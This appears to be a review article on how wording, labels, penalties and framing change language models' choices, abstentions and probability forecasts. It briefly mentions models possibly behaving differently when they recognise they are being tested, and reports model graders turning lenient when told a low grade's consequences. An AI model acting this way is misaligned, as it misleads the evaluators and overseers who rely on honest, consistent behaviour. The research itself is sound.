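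People also differ from one another more than a model's runs do. A gap of 50 points could arise if half of a group switched with the wording and the other half chose the same option either way. In Bini and colleagues' study, GPT-4 switched in every run and Llama 3 70B in none. Bini and colleagues call an answer human-like if it matches what most people choose, so GPT-4 counts as human-like on this question even though its 100 runs show none of the disagreement found among 100 people.

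## Whether models answer the question or recognise the experiment

A model that switches programmes when Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem is reworded may be responding to the wording, or it may be reproducing the published result. The problem appears in textbooks, lecture notes and many papers, usually next to its result, and developers train models on large amounts of such text. This is an example of contamination, the presence of a test or its known result in a model's training data.

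Descriptions of the experiment in a model's training data can distort the result in either direction. The model may reproduce the switch in answers because the descriptions report it. But many of them also present the switch as a mistake, so the model may avoid it on the famous problem and still switch on an unfamiliar one.

Familiar wording helps models on ordinary exams too. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) examines MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of subjects from law to science, and classifies 13.8% of its questions as contaminated. Changing the surface wording lowered six models' accuracy by an average of 7 percentage points, and by almost 20 points in law and ethics.

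A model may still treat a famous item as the original after a few of its words have changed. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 moral scenarios from published studies and made small edits that greatly changed their meaning. People rated cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" at −2.9 on average, where negative numbers mean the act is wrong. When the purpose became "to shave him", their average rose to 0.5, but GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.9 to −3.8.

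The model may have mistaken "shave" for a typing error. That is less likely to explain its rating of someone who closes a lift door on an "elderly mosquito" instead of an elderly neighbour. People's average rating rose from −2.4 to 1.2, while the model's went from −3.5 to −3.3. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and it did respond to some of the edits, but an invented scenario should clearly differ from the original in more than a word or two.

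### Naming the experiment

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, independent researcher Joy Bose tested whether a model's answers depend on knowing which experiment it is in. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B chose between a safe and a risky option, described in terms of either gains or losses. In the named condition, the instructions before the question named the psychological experiment the model was taking part in. In the blind condition, they presented the same choice as a routine task, without psychological terms.

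Bose used two scenarios, the classic disease outbreak and an invented logistics failure with the same structure. Some prompts also included a sentence giving the model a character, either an agreeable one who was warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony, or a sceptical one who was independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing with others. The table shows the framing gap in percentage points for each combination.

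| Scenario | Experiment named? | No character | Agreeable | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease outbreak | No | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Disease outbreak | Yes | 62 | 56 | −32 |
| Logistics failure | No | 2 | 4 | −14 |
| Logistics failure | Yes | 79 | 54 | −46 |

When the prompt neither gave the model a character to play nor named the experiment, the model chose the safe option almost every time under both wordings. Naming the experiment widened the gap between the wordings to 61.9 percentage points on the outbreak question and 78.7 points on the invented scenario. The gap in people is about 50 points.

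The effect reversed when the prompt both named the experiment and described the model as sceptical. The model gambled more often under gain wording than under loss wording, which is the opposite of what people do. One possible reason is that it recognised the expected result and followed the instruction to be comfortable disagreeing. Bose treats these results as effects of the sentences themselves, since a one-line description may not give a model anything like a personality.

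The model does not seem to have been repeating the published percentages. If it had, the gap should have been larger on the outbreak, where those percentages come from, than on the invented scenario. When the outbreak question named the experiment, the model also chose the safe option more often than people did in 1981, in 99% of gain-worded runs (compared with 72% of people) and 38% of loss-worded runs (compared with 22%).

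Bose therefore suggests that the model may have learned a general script in which people in framing experiments avoid risks with gains and take them with losses. It could apply that script to any scenario once it recognised the type of experiment. Another possibility is that the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. To separate these explanations, Bose proposes mislabelling the experiment, such as by telling the model that a framing problem is a study of something else. If the framing gap disappeared, the model would probably be following whatever the label described.

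Another experiment in the study shows what memory of a specific test might look like. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, people judge the length of lines after hearing several others give the same wrong answer. When the prompt named the experiment and gave Llama 3.3 70B an agreeable character, the model went along with the wrong answer in 46% of runs on the classic lines, but in 4% when the task used invented strings of symbols. The framing gap did not collapse in this way.

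However, each version of the framing test used only one scenario, so the difference between 62 and 79 points could come from something particular to the logistics story. The difference also disappeared when the character was agreeable. The evidence that the effect persists in a new scenario is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is larger there.

The results may also be specific to gpt-oss-120B, the only model given the framing test. It reasons before answering, unlike the six models that changed their answers on Chandramouli and Gernand's mirrored scenarios. Most of those scenarios were not about disease.

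### When the choice stays the same but the probability moves

The wording may have influenced the model even though the gap in the blind condition was near zero. When a model nearly always picks the same option, a large relative change in how often it picks the other one can produce only a small gap. Suppose the model chose the safe option 99.9% of the time under gain wording and 98% under loss wording. Its chance of gambling would have risen twentyfold, from 0.1% to 2%, but the framing gap would be only 1.9 points.

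Counting choices alone would miss shifts of this kind in Jev, the model that also returns a probability for each option. In the tests by Imperatrice and colleagues, Jev nearly always chose the certain option, but loss wording raised the probability it gave the gamble by 34 points in the classic problem and lowered it by about 11 in the edited one. Jev gambled in only 15 of 500 loss-worded runs of the classic problem, all of them when the gamble was listed first.

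A shift in a model's probabilities can have practical effects even if its preferred option stays the same. Imperatrice and colleagues give the example of a customer-service system that handles a request automatically if the model gives that option a probability of at least 80%, and otherwise passes it to a person. If the probability fell from 83% to 77%, the request would go to a person instead.

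A famous problem can also hide a model's errors, and testing Jev on one alone would have been very misleading. On a classic question like the Linda problem, Jev correctly rated an occupation as more likely than the same occupation plus membership of an activist group in all 500 runs. On an edited version, it was wrong in all 500 runs, with an average confidence of about 95%. Across 30 further scenarios, it was wrong 54% of the time. The researchers note that these results do not prove Jev had memorised the classic question.

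Researchers can also look for hidden shifts in ordinary language models. If a model's weights are public, researchers can read the probability of each answer directly. Otherwise, they can ask the question many times at a normal temperature and count the answers. They should also choose odds that make the model pick each option reasonably often, and keep those odds the same under both wordings.

### Option labels and order

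The layout of a question can change the answer even when the model has never seen the scenario. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated an earlier study in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model chooses who survives. The original prompts called the two outcomes "Case 1" and "Case 2". Relabelling them "(A)" and "(B)" changed 53% of the answers from Llama 2 7B and 20% of those from the much larger Llama 3.1 70B.

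Oh and Demberg also swapped the order of the cases, changed the punctuation and made other small edits. Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer across all 16 formats in only about 13% of the dilemmas. It was more consistent when choosing between humans and pets, so its answers were not simply random. These models are old, but the study shows how easily a format can produce what looks like a moral preference.

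The earlier study also failed to balance the order of the outcomes. In all 24,831 dilemmas that set passengers against pedestrians, the option that saved the passengers had the same label. A model that always chose "(B)" would therefore have seemed to strongly favour one of the two groups.

The same mistake could create a framing gap even when framing has no effect. Suppose a model picks whichever option comes first in 70% of runs, whether the wording mentions gains or losses. If the researcher puts the safe option first under gain wording and the gamble first under loss wording, the model will choose the safe option 70% of the time under gain wording and 30% under loss wording. Using each order in half of the runs under both wordings would bring this 40-point gap to zero.

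Models often favour the first option. In *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues told ten models that several outcomes were equally likely, then measured how likely the models were to write each one next. When the outcomes were "A" and "B", the models gave "A" a probability of between 72% and 99%, although they could correctly answer that the chances were equal when asked directly.

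Models may favour "A" because it came first in the list or because they prefer the letter itself. The meaning of a label can matter too, since one Mistral model preferred "Left" to "Right" even when "Right" came first.

However, models don't always favour the first option. In one of Imperatrice and colleagues' tests, Jev chose between a programme that eliminated one risk and another that prevented more harm overall. It picked the programme that prevented more harm in 99.6% of runs when that programme came last, but in 65.6% when it came first. Because the direction of the order effect varies, researchers cannot apply one standard correction and have to test both orders.

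### The word "not"

A model may also answer differently because it handles the word "not" badly. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, asked 23 models whether they agreed with proposals about 14 ethical dilemmas. In one dilemma, a repairman who cannot afford surgery for his daughter could easily rob a store. Someone who agrees that he should rob it ought to disagree with the statement that he should not rob it.

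The study used four wordings and converted every answer into a vote for or against the action. On average, the wordings with the highest and lowest shares of votes for the action differed by 52 percentage points. This figure overstates the effect of "not", partly because two of the wordings also mentioned the goal, as in "save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store", which gives the model a new reason to agree. Taking the largest difference among four wordings also inflates the figure, because some of that difference is chance.

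*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), a companion audit of 16 models, separates the simple pair from the other wordings. The share of votes for the action changed as follows.

| Models | "Should" | "Should not" |
|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 24% | 77% |
| US commercial models | 25% | 34% |
| Chinese models | 37% | 21% |

The small models mostly rejected both statements, agreeing with "should" 24% of the time and with "should not" 23% of the time. They seem to approve of robbery in the first row, when they read that it is wrong, because the scoring counts disagreement with "he should not rob the store" as a vote for robbing it. They may have ignored the word "not", or tended to answer "disagree" whatever the statement was.

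Human coders read 198 responses, 102 of which the scoring had counted as votes for the action. They found that the model had not supported the action in 39 of those 102, and that its written reasons opposed it in 25 of the 39. The models had to give their verdict before their reasons, so the audit measured quick answers rather than considered ones.

Reasoning reduced Grok 4.1's largest difference between wordings from 47 to 20 points in the companion audit. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, however, other model families improved less, and reasoning made some models less consistent on particular dilemmas.

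These results matter for inverted pairs, which ask for the probability of an outcome and of its opposite. If a model overlooks the "not" in "the dam will not fail", it may give nearly the same low probability for both outcomes. The two answers would then add up to far less than 100% for reasons unrelated to optimism or severity. Asking whether the dam will "hold" avoids this problem.

### A test that separates the explanations

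A better test would begin with scenarios unlikely to resemble anything in the training data. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) is a useful example. Some of its 1,000 medical scenarios used made-up names, such as "Glimber medicine" and "Drizzlemorn disorder", and one experiment ran each scenario ten times.

Invented scenarios risk giving the model too little information. Bose also tested anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull an estimate towards it. When asked about real facts, gpt-oss-120B gave the figure it had learned, and the arbitrary number had no effect. When asked about invented quantities, it gave roughly the arbitrary number, which was the only information it had. An invented scenario should therefore include enough evidence for a sensible answer.

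To test gain-loss framing, a researcher could write 40 such scenarios, each with mirrored gain and loss wordings. Each wording would have three paraphrases, two orders for the options and two sets of labels, making 24 prompts per scenario (2 × 3 × 2 × 2). Running each prompt ten times would produce 9,600 answers, fewer than Chandramouli and Gernand collected.

The pattern of results would help show what caused a gap. If the gap appeared on the disease problem but not in the invented scenarios, memory would be the most likely explanation. If it appeared only when the prompt named the experiment, the model would probably be giving the answers it associates with that experiment. A gap that depended on the paraphrase, order or labels would suggest an effect of format. If the gap stayed the same through all these changes, the gain or loss wording itself would be the best explanation, though it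 would still be unclear whether the model was following a habit or treating the wording as information.

A question that mentions a consequence needs a control version that adds a harmless sentence of the same length instead, because irrelevant details can change a model's answer. When Imperatrice and colleagues asked Jev to sentence a shoplifter, its sentences averaged 6.3 months if the prompt mentioned a dice total of 2 and 6.8 months if the total was 12.

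The table gives invented results for four versions of the dam question, averaged over many dams and many runs. The sentence about the view is the control.

| Sentence added to the question | Average estimate of failure |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| The top of the dam has a fine view | 28% |
| A failure would flood empty land | 29% |
| A failure would flood a town | 32% |

The estimate is 12 points higher when the question mentions the town than when it is plain (32 − 20). The control sentence about the view, which mentions no consequence, raises the estimate by 8 points. That leaves 4 points (32 − 28), a third of the original difference. The version about empty land shows that mentioning a flood of any kind accounts for 1 of those points and the severity of the flood for the other 3.

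Even the 4-point shift could be due to the particular scenarios chosen. Suppose the difference between the town and view versions varies across dams with a standard deviation of 12 points. With 36 dams, the standard error of the average difference is 12/√36, or 2 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 8 points. With 144 dams, the standard error is 1 point and the interval narrows to about 2 to 6 points.

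Asking about the same 36 dams more often would not have the same benefit. Similarly, Imperatrice and colleagues ran each version 250 times, which measures Jev's response to two framing problems very precisely but provides little evidence about how it would respond to a third.

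## Telling a model what will follow from its answer

A question can also state a consequence of the answer itself, such as losing points for a mistake. A higher penalty should make a model decline to answer more often, but most tested models adjust too little, and some hardly adjust at all. How a prompt offers the option of declining often matters more than the size of the penalty.

### When to answer and when to abstain

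Under the scoring rule described earlier, a correct answer earned 1 point, a mistake lost 3, and declining to answer scored 0, so answering raised the expected score only when the model had more than a 75% chance of being right. In general, if a mistake loses k points and the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is p − k(1 − p). This is positive only when p is greater than k/(1 + k), which is 50% when k = 1 and 90% when k = 9. A model with a 60% chance of being right gains an average of 0.2 points by answering when k = 1, but loses an average of 0.6 when k = 3.

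Under asymmetric loss, the same fraction determined which figure an engineer should report, but here it determines whether to answer at all.

A prompt can create the same incentive by rewarding abstention. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0 and abstaining earns 0.75, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being correct is above 75%. The threshold is the same with a 3-point penalty for wrong answers.

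### Models that keep answering

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, that they would lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. The models took three tests, ranging from school mathematics to the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam. The penalty had almost no effect on how often they declined to answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure, but the models still answered nearly every question.

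Many of these answers conflicted with the models' own stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini's confidence averaged 67% when the penalty was 10 or more, although even a penalty of 10 requires 91% confidence to justify answering. Only 26% of its decisions matched the rule for when to answer. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

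The researchers then applied the rule themselves, discarding answers whose stated confidence was too low. On Humanity's Last Exam, this improved all ten models' scores at high penalties, but they all stayed below zero, the score a model would get by never answering.

Overconfidence explains why the rule did not help more. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that 11 models were too sure of their answers on average, especially on hard tasks. Suppose a model says it is 95% sure but is right only 70% of the time. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, the model would follow the rule by answering but lose an average of 2 points per question.

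Models may also be able to weigh a penalty but fail to do so while working on a difficult question. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested a scoring rule under which a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could never raise the score. On graduate-level science questions, models declined only 6% to 42% of the time. When the researchers replaced the questions with a simple gamble scored the same way, models declined 93% to 99% of the time.

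Models scored better when the task was split into three prompts, one for the answer, one for the model's confidence in it, and one for the decision. With an 8-point penalty for mistakes, this raised the average score of six models on the science questions from −3.5 to −1.3 points per question. Listing the same steps in a single prompt barely helped. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also did much better with separate prompts, so training in reasoning had not solved the problem.

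### Abstaining more without following the threshold

More capable models respond in the right direction. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The prompts offered credit for abstaining, in amounts equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer. The models abstained more as this credit rose, but at the equivalents of 3 and 9 points all four scored worse than if they had abstained on every question. This means fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right at 3 points, and fewer than 90% at 9 points.

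Kalai and colleagues partly blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most popular tests give no credit for abstaining, so k is zero and guessing is always the best strategy. All four models scored better at every penalty above zero when they answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed.

A model can also abstain more without following the threshold at all. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tested 12 versions of four small open models on 500 factual questions. Some prompts included an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". The table shows how often the models abstained on average.

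| Prompt | No scoring rule | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At the 75% threshold, adding the line raised the abstention rate by 71 percentage points. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% had almost no effect on abstention with the line and slightly lowered it without the line. Without the line, the models made inconsistent decisions on an average of 13.5% of questions, such as declining a question at one threshold and answering it at a stricter one.

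With the line, abstention was already so high at the 50% threshold that it had little room to rise. But four other models abstained between 38% and 66% of the time with the line, and their abstention rose by at most 3.4 points.

The small models had some useful information about which of their answers were right. The researchers asked each model whether its own answer was correct, adjusted the result using questions with known answers, and applied the threshold outside the model. At the 50% threshold, this method answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right, whereas the models answered only 7% with the "I abstain" line. But the method could do worse than the "I abstain" line when the adjustment came from a different set of questions.

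Giving the models the probability didn't solve the problem either. In another test, the prompt showed a model its own answer, stated the chance that it was correct and asked whether to give that answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the small models averaged 0.04. They averaged 0.18 when the prompt left out the question and answer, which fits Wu and colleagues' finding that models handle a gamble on its own better.

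### Why the results differ

A stated confidence threshold may be easier for a model to apply than a penalty, because the model doesn't have to work out the threshold itself. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) told four models to abstain if their confidence was below a given level, which ranged from 0% to 100%. The researchers had already measured each model's confidence on the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions, when abstaining was not an option. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its decisions depended about equally on the threshold and on its confidence.

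But GPT-4o was far too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, yet it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46%. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, GPT-4o declined 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%, although a random guess among the four options had a 25% chance of being right. The prompt described abstaining as asking another model for advice, which may have made it more attractive than giving no answer.

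The exact wording also mattered. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases and chose one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's results therefore show that it can respond to a threshold, but not that it usually does.

Rewarding abstention may work better than punishing mistakes. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) offered 1 point for a correct answer and 0.4 for abstaining, and took away 1 point for a mistake. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right, p, is above 70%, because p − (1 − p) must be greater than 0.4. The prompt also asked for the model's confidence and listed principles such as telling the truth. Compared with a plain question, this prompt reduced the share of questions GPT-5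 mini answered from 97% to 56%, and the share of those answers that were wrong from 53% to 36%. GPT-5 mini still answered too often, since only 64% of its answers were right, which is below the 70% threshold.

When Zong and colleagues varied the parts of the prompt, the reward for abstaining had the strongest effect. This seems to conflict with the small models' results, where raising the reward from 0.5 to 0.9 did not increase abstention. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* suggests that whether abstaining earns anything matters more than how much it earns. That could also help explain Wang and colleagues' flat results, because their prompts gave no reward for abstaining. But the studies used different models and questions, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference contributed.

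### When the prompt does not state the cost

People who ask for medical or legal information rarely say how many points a model would lose for a mistake, so the model has to judge the stakes from the question. In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 15,000 questions, half of which a model should decline, for example because they lack necessary information. Language models set the penalty for each question by repeatedly comparing four questions and picking the ones where a mistake would be most and least serious. On a sample of 1,500 questions, their ranking correlated at 0.71 with one based on human judgments.

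The scoring also penalizes declining an answerable question, since the user may have to seek help elsewhere. If a mistake loses k points and declining loses c points, a model should answer when its confidence is above (k − c)/(1 + k). With a 10-point penalty for mistakes, this threshold is 91% if declining has no penalty and 73% with the benchmark's usual penalty of 2 points.

Four models answered the questions with no extra instruction, with a hint about refusing, or with a reminder to assess the risk before answering. The table shows their scores on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

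| Model | No extra instruction | Hint about refusing | Reminder to assess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The hint about refusing improved every model's score, while the reminder about risk made little difference to two of them. Refusing is the right response to half of the questions, so a model could raise its score just by refusing more often. The improvements therefore don't show that the models became more careful when mistakes had serious consequences.

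Reasoning before answering had mixed effects. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly answered 77% of the answerable questions, up from 61% without reasoning. But it declined to answer 63% of the unanswerable questions, down from 79%.

### Tips and threats

Some users promise a model money or threaten to punish it, hoping for better answers. For example, *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested prompts that offered GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tips of between $1 and $1,000 "for a perfect response". A tip carries no penalty for a wrong answer, so it gives the model no reason to abstain, whereas a threat to punish mistakes does.

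A threat could therefore seem to improve a model's accuracy without helping it find more right answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. After a threat, it declines 20 of them, including 15 it would have got wrong. It now gets 55 of 80 answers right, so its accuracy rises from 60% to 69% even though it gives five fewer correct answers. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) similarly argues that praise for caution or for confident brevity can change the mix of hedged and confidently wrong answers when the questions are equally hard. A fair test of tips or threats should report how many questions the model answered as well as how many it got right.

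### Consequences that should not matter

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) found in *Context Over Content* that models grading other models' answers became more lenient when told what a low grade would lead to, even though a grade should depend on the quality of the work and not on the grade's consequences.

So models can respond weakly to a penalty that should change their decision, yet still be swayed by a consequence that should not affect their judgment. This may be because responding correctly to a penalty takes several steps. The model has to estimate its chance of being right, work out the threshold the penalty implies and compare the two, whereas becoming more lenient requires no calculation. A model might learn leniency from text in which people grade gently when a low mark would do harm, or from post-training that rewards kind replies.

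In Wang and colleagues' study, the models' stated confidence stayed about the same as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, which is correct. Their decisions also stayed the same, but those should have changed.

The evidence on penalties and grading also comes from different tasks, and a loss of points is more abstract than harm to someone. A better comparison would give one model two versions of each question, both describing the same harm from a mistake. One version would ask only how likely the model's answer is to be right, and the other would let it answer or abstain. As the described harm grew, the model should abstain more often, but its stated chance of being right should stay the same.

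## Using a model as a forecaster

Most of the large wording effects described so far concern choices, so they don't show whether a model's forecasts would change. For example, a model could switch programmes in the disease problem when the wording changes, but still give a dam the same chance of failing however that question is worded. The experiments with penalties mostly measured whether a model answered at all.

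Less evidence applies directly to forecasts. Models seldom changed an estimate because someone wanted the outcome, except when they were playing a sports fan. OptimismBench found that many models overrate whichever outcome a question names. The prompts in both cases either stated the probability or described an invented situation with no correct answer. Forecasts of real events are easier to judge because we eventually learn whether the event happened.

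### How accurate the forecasts are

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, with a web search tool, on questions from ForecastBench, a regularly updated forecasting benchmark. It scored 0.152 on questions published between May and July 2026. The researchers describe such systems as competitive with expert human forecasters, but they did not score people on the same questions. GPT-5.1 is about a year old, and newer models may do better.

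In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, forecast all 104 matches. None had a better Brier score than the betting market.

Scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. *Foresight Arena* (2026) gives early ForecastBench scores of 0.096 for superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record), 0.121 for the general public and 0.122 to 0.136 for leading models of 2024. GPT-5.1's higher score may reflect harder questions rather than a decline in models.

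A good Brier score does not rule out a severity effect. Suppose a model is well calibrated, so that events it rates at 20% happen 20% of the time, except that it adds 3 percentage points whenever a question mentions a disaster. Its expected Brier score on those questions rises by only 0.03², or 0.0009, which a benchmark could easily miss. But the same 3 points would raise a forecast of a dam's chance of failure from 1% to 4%, which would quadruple the expected loss calculated from it.

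### Checking forecasts against each other

Researchers can find some forecasting errors before anyone knows the outcome, by asking a model related questions and checking whether its answers are consistent. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested models on ten consistency rules in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. One of them, complementarity, requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 100%.

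A bettor could make money from a forecaster who breaks this rule. Suppose a model gives an event a 70% chance and, in a separate conversation, gives its opposite 45%. Suppose also that, for each outcome, the model would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if that outcome occurs, at a price matching its forecast. The bettor sells the model both tickets, for 70 cents and 45 cents, and collects $1.15. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the bettor owes $1 and keeps 15 cents whatever happens. If the two answers added up to 85%, the bettor would instead buy both tickets for 85 cents and collect $1.

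A bettor could exploit a model in the same way. Suppose mentioning a flooded town raised the model's estimate that the dam will fail from 20% to 26% without adding evidence. After asking the plain question, the bettor could buy a ticket from the model for 20 cents that pays $1 if the dam fails, then ask the question that mentions the town and sell the ticket back for 26 cents.

Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee if the prices moved with each trade. A pair of forecasts fails their check if it is at least about as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. By their formula, the 70% and 45% pair is more than twice as inconsistent as that. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed 58% of these checks on questions from forecasting websites and 52% on questions based on news articles. It did better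 on rules such as "the dam fails and floods the town" being no more likely than "the dam fails", failing 27% and 18% of those checks respectively.

More consistent models also tended to be more accurate overall, but complementarity alone was a poor guide to accuracy. A model that answered 50% to every question would never violate the rule. The correlation between a model's violations and its Brier score was 0.60 on the website questions and −0.36 on the news questions.

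Later models still break the rule. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested Jev, the model that returns a probability for each option, and Qwen3.8-27B. The totals of Jev's paired answers were off from 100% by an average of 6.4 points. Qwen's totals averaged 26 points too low when the researchers used the probability of its first word being "yes", and 5 points too high when they asked it to write a figure. The same model can therefore seem to underrate or overrate the outcomes it is asked about, depending on how researchers obtain the probability.

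GPT-5.1 also broke the rule in the forecasts that Yuan, Alur and colleagues collected. The root-mean-square gap between a pair's total and 100%, a measure that gives large misses extra weight, was about 22 points. Averaging ten runs of each question cut it to about 11 points. Averaging ten runs should remove nine tenths of the random part of the squared error, so these figures imply that about 85% of the squared error was random. The remaining systematic gap was about 8 points, so a single inverted pair is weak evidence of a model's usual tendency.

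### Simulated experts on cyber risk

Some risk researchers already use models in place of scarce human experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) compared expert and model estimates for a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI assistance would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance that each step would succeed, and the damage. They gave separate estimates for AI systems able to solve increasingly hard test tasks, then discussed and revised their answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the same estimates in the role of five invented experts.

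The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound because the risk model multiplies its parts. If the estimates of attackers, attempts and damage were each halved, the total risk would fall to one eighth, even with identical probabilities. The human experts estimated much larger increases in total risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

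The simulated experts also disagreed with one another less than the human experts did. All five were the same model with different descriptions, so their narrow range of answers is weak evidence that the answers are precise, though it might reflect real agreement.

The model's estimates rose less consistently with task difficulty than the human experts' did. Sometimes it predicted that an AI system would help attackers less if it could solve a harder task, even though, according to the prompt, the system could solve all the easier ones too. The human experts saw all the tasks at once, which may have helped them keep their estimates in order. The model might also have judged the difficulty of some tasks more accurately than the researchers did when they ranked them.

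Models and experts can agree closely and both be wrong. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), based on a workshop, notes that simulated experts' estimates of cyber risk have been coherent and plausible, but researchers still need to show that they are accurate. The comparison also cannot reveal a severity effect, because every question was about a harmful attack. If people and models both exaggerated the chance of harm, they could still agree.

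Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested simulated experts on questions with known answers. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 predicted how often AI agents succeeded on three cybersecurity benchmarks, after seeing other agents' results. The models' average errors were between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points. Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the ransomware study and traced one systematic gap between models and people to a question that didn't make clear what to assume. The estimates became consistent once they clarified the question.

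### The format of the answer

The format in which people give a probability can change their estimate far more than mentioning a consequence does. In a public survey published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2023, people estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. When the question asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave examples of other risks, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

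The difference came from the format, since both versions asked about extinction. The examples may explain part of it, because they show people what very small chances look like. The survey doesn't show how models would respond, but anyone comparing a model's answers with and without a mention of consequences should keep the response format the same. Asking about rare events in both formats is also useful for checking whether the answers agree.

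### Asking for the event and the consequence separately

A forecaster can keep a consequence out of the first estimate by asking about it afterwards. Suppose an island's government wants to know whether a storm will close its only port this season and cause a fuel shortage. It could put three questions to the model, each in a separate conversation with the same evidence about the weather and the port:

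1. What is the probability that a storm will close the port this season?
2. Suppose a storm closes the port. What is the probability of a fuel shortage?
3. What is the probability that no storm will close the port this season?

The first question does not mention the shortage, although the shortage may still affect the model's answer. The second asks about the consequence assuming the event has happened, which keeps the two probabilities separate. The third is the inverted form of the first, and asking them in separate conversations keeps the model from subtracting its first answer from 100.

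Suppose the model answers 70% to the first question and 45% to the third. The total is 115%, so at least one answer is wrong. The 45% implies a 55% chance that the port will close, and averaging this with the 70% gives 62.5%. Rescaling the two answers to add up to 100% gives 70/115, or 60.9%. Paleka and colleagues derive a third method, which averages the two estimates as log-odds. The odds are 70/30 and 55/45, or about 2.33 and 1.22. The square root of their product is about 1.69, which is a probability of 62.8%.

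Each method makes a different assumption about the error. The last column of the table shows each method's result for a rare event that the model rates 5% likely, after rating its opposite 99% likely.

| Method | Assumption | 70% and 45% | 5% and 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Both answers are too high by the same number of points | 62.5% | 3.0% |
| Rescaling | Both answers are too high by the same proportion | 60.9% | 4.8% |
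| Averaging log-odds | Both answers overstate the odds by the same factor | 62.8% | 2.3% |

The choice of assumption hardly matters for the port, but for the rare event the highest figure is more than twice the lowest. Rescaling takes most of the excess from the larger answer, so it barely changes the 5%. Without past forecasts to show which assumption fits the model, it would be better to report the whole range.

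These methods also treat the two answers as equally reliable, which may be wrong. In Yuan, Alur and colleagues' data, GPT-5.1 had a worse Brier score on the opposite questions (0.176) than on the originals (0.152). If the opposite question usually gets a worse answer, that answer should count for less. None of the methods can correct a severity effect that leaves the two probabilities adding up to 100%.

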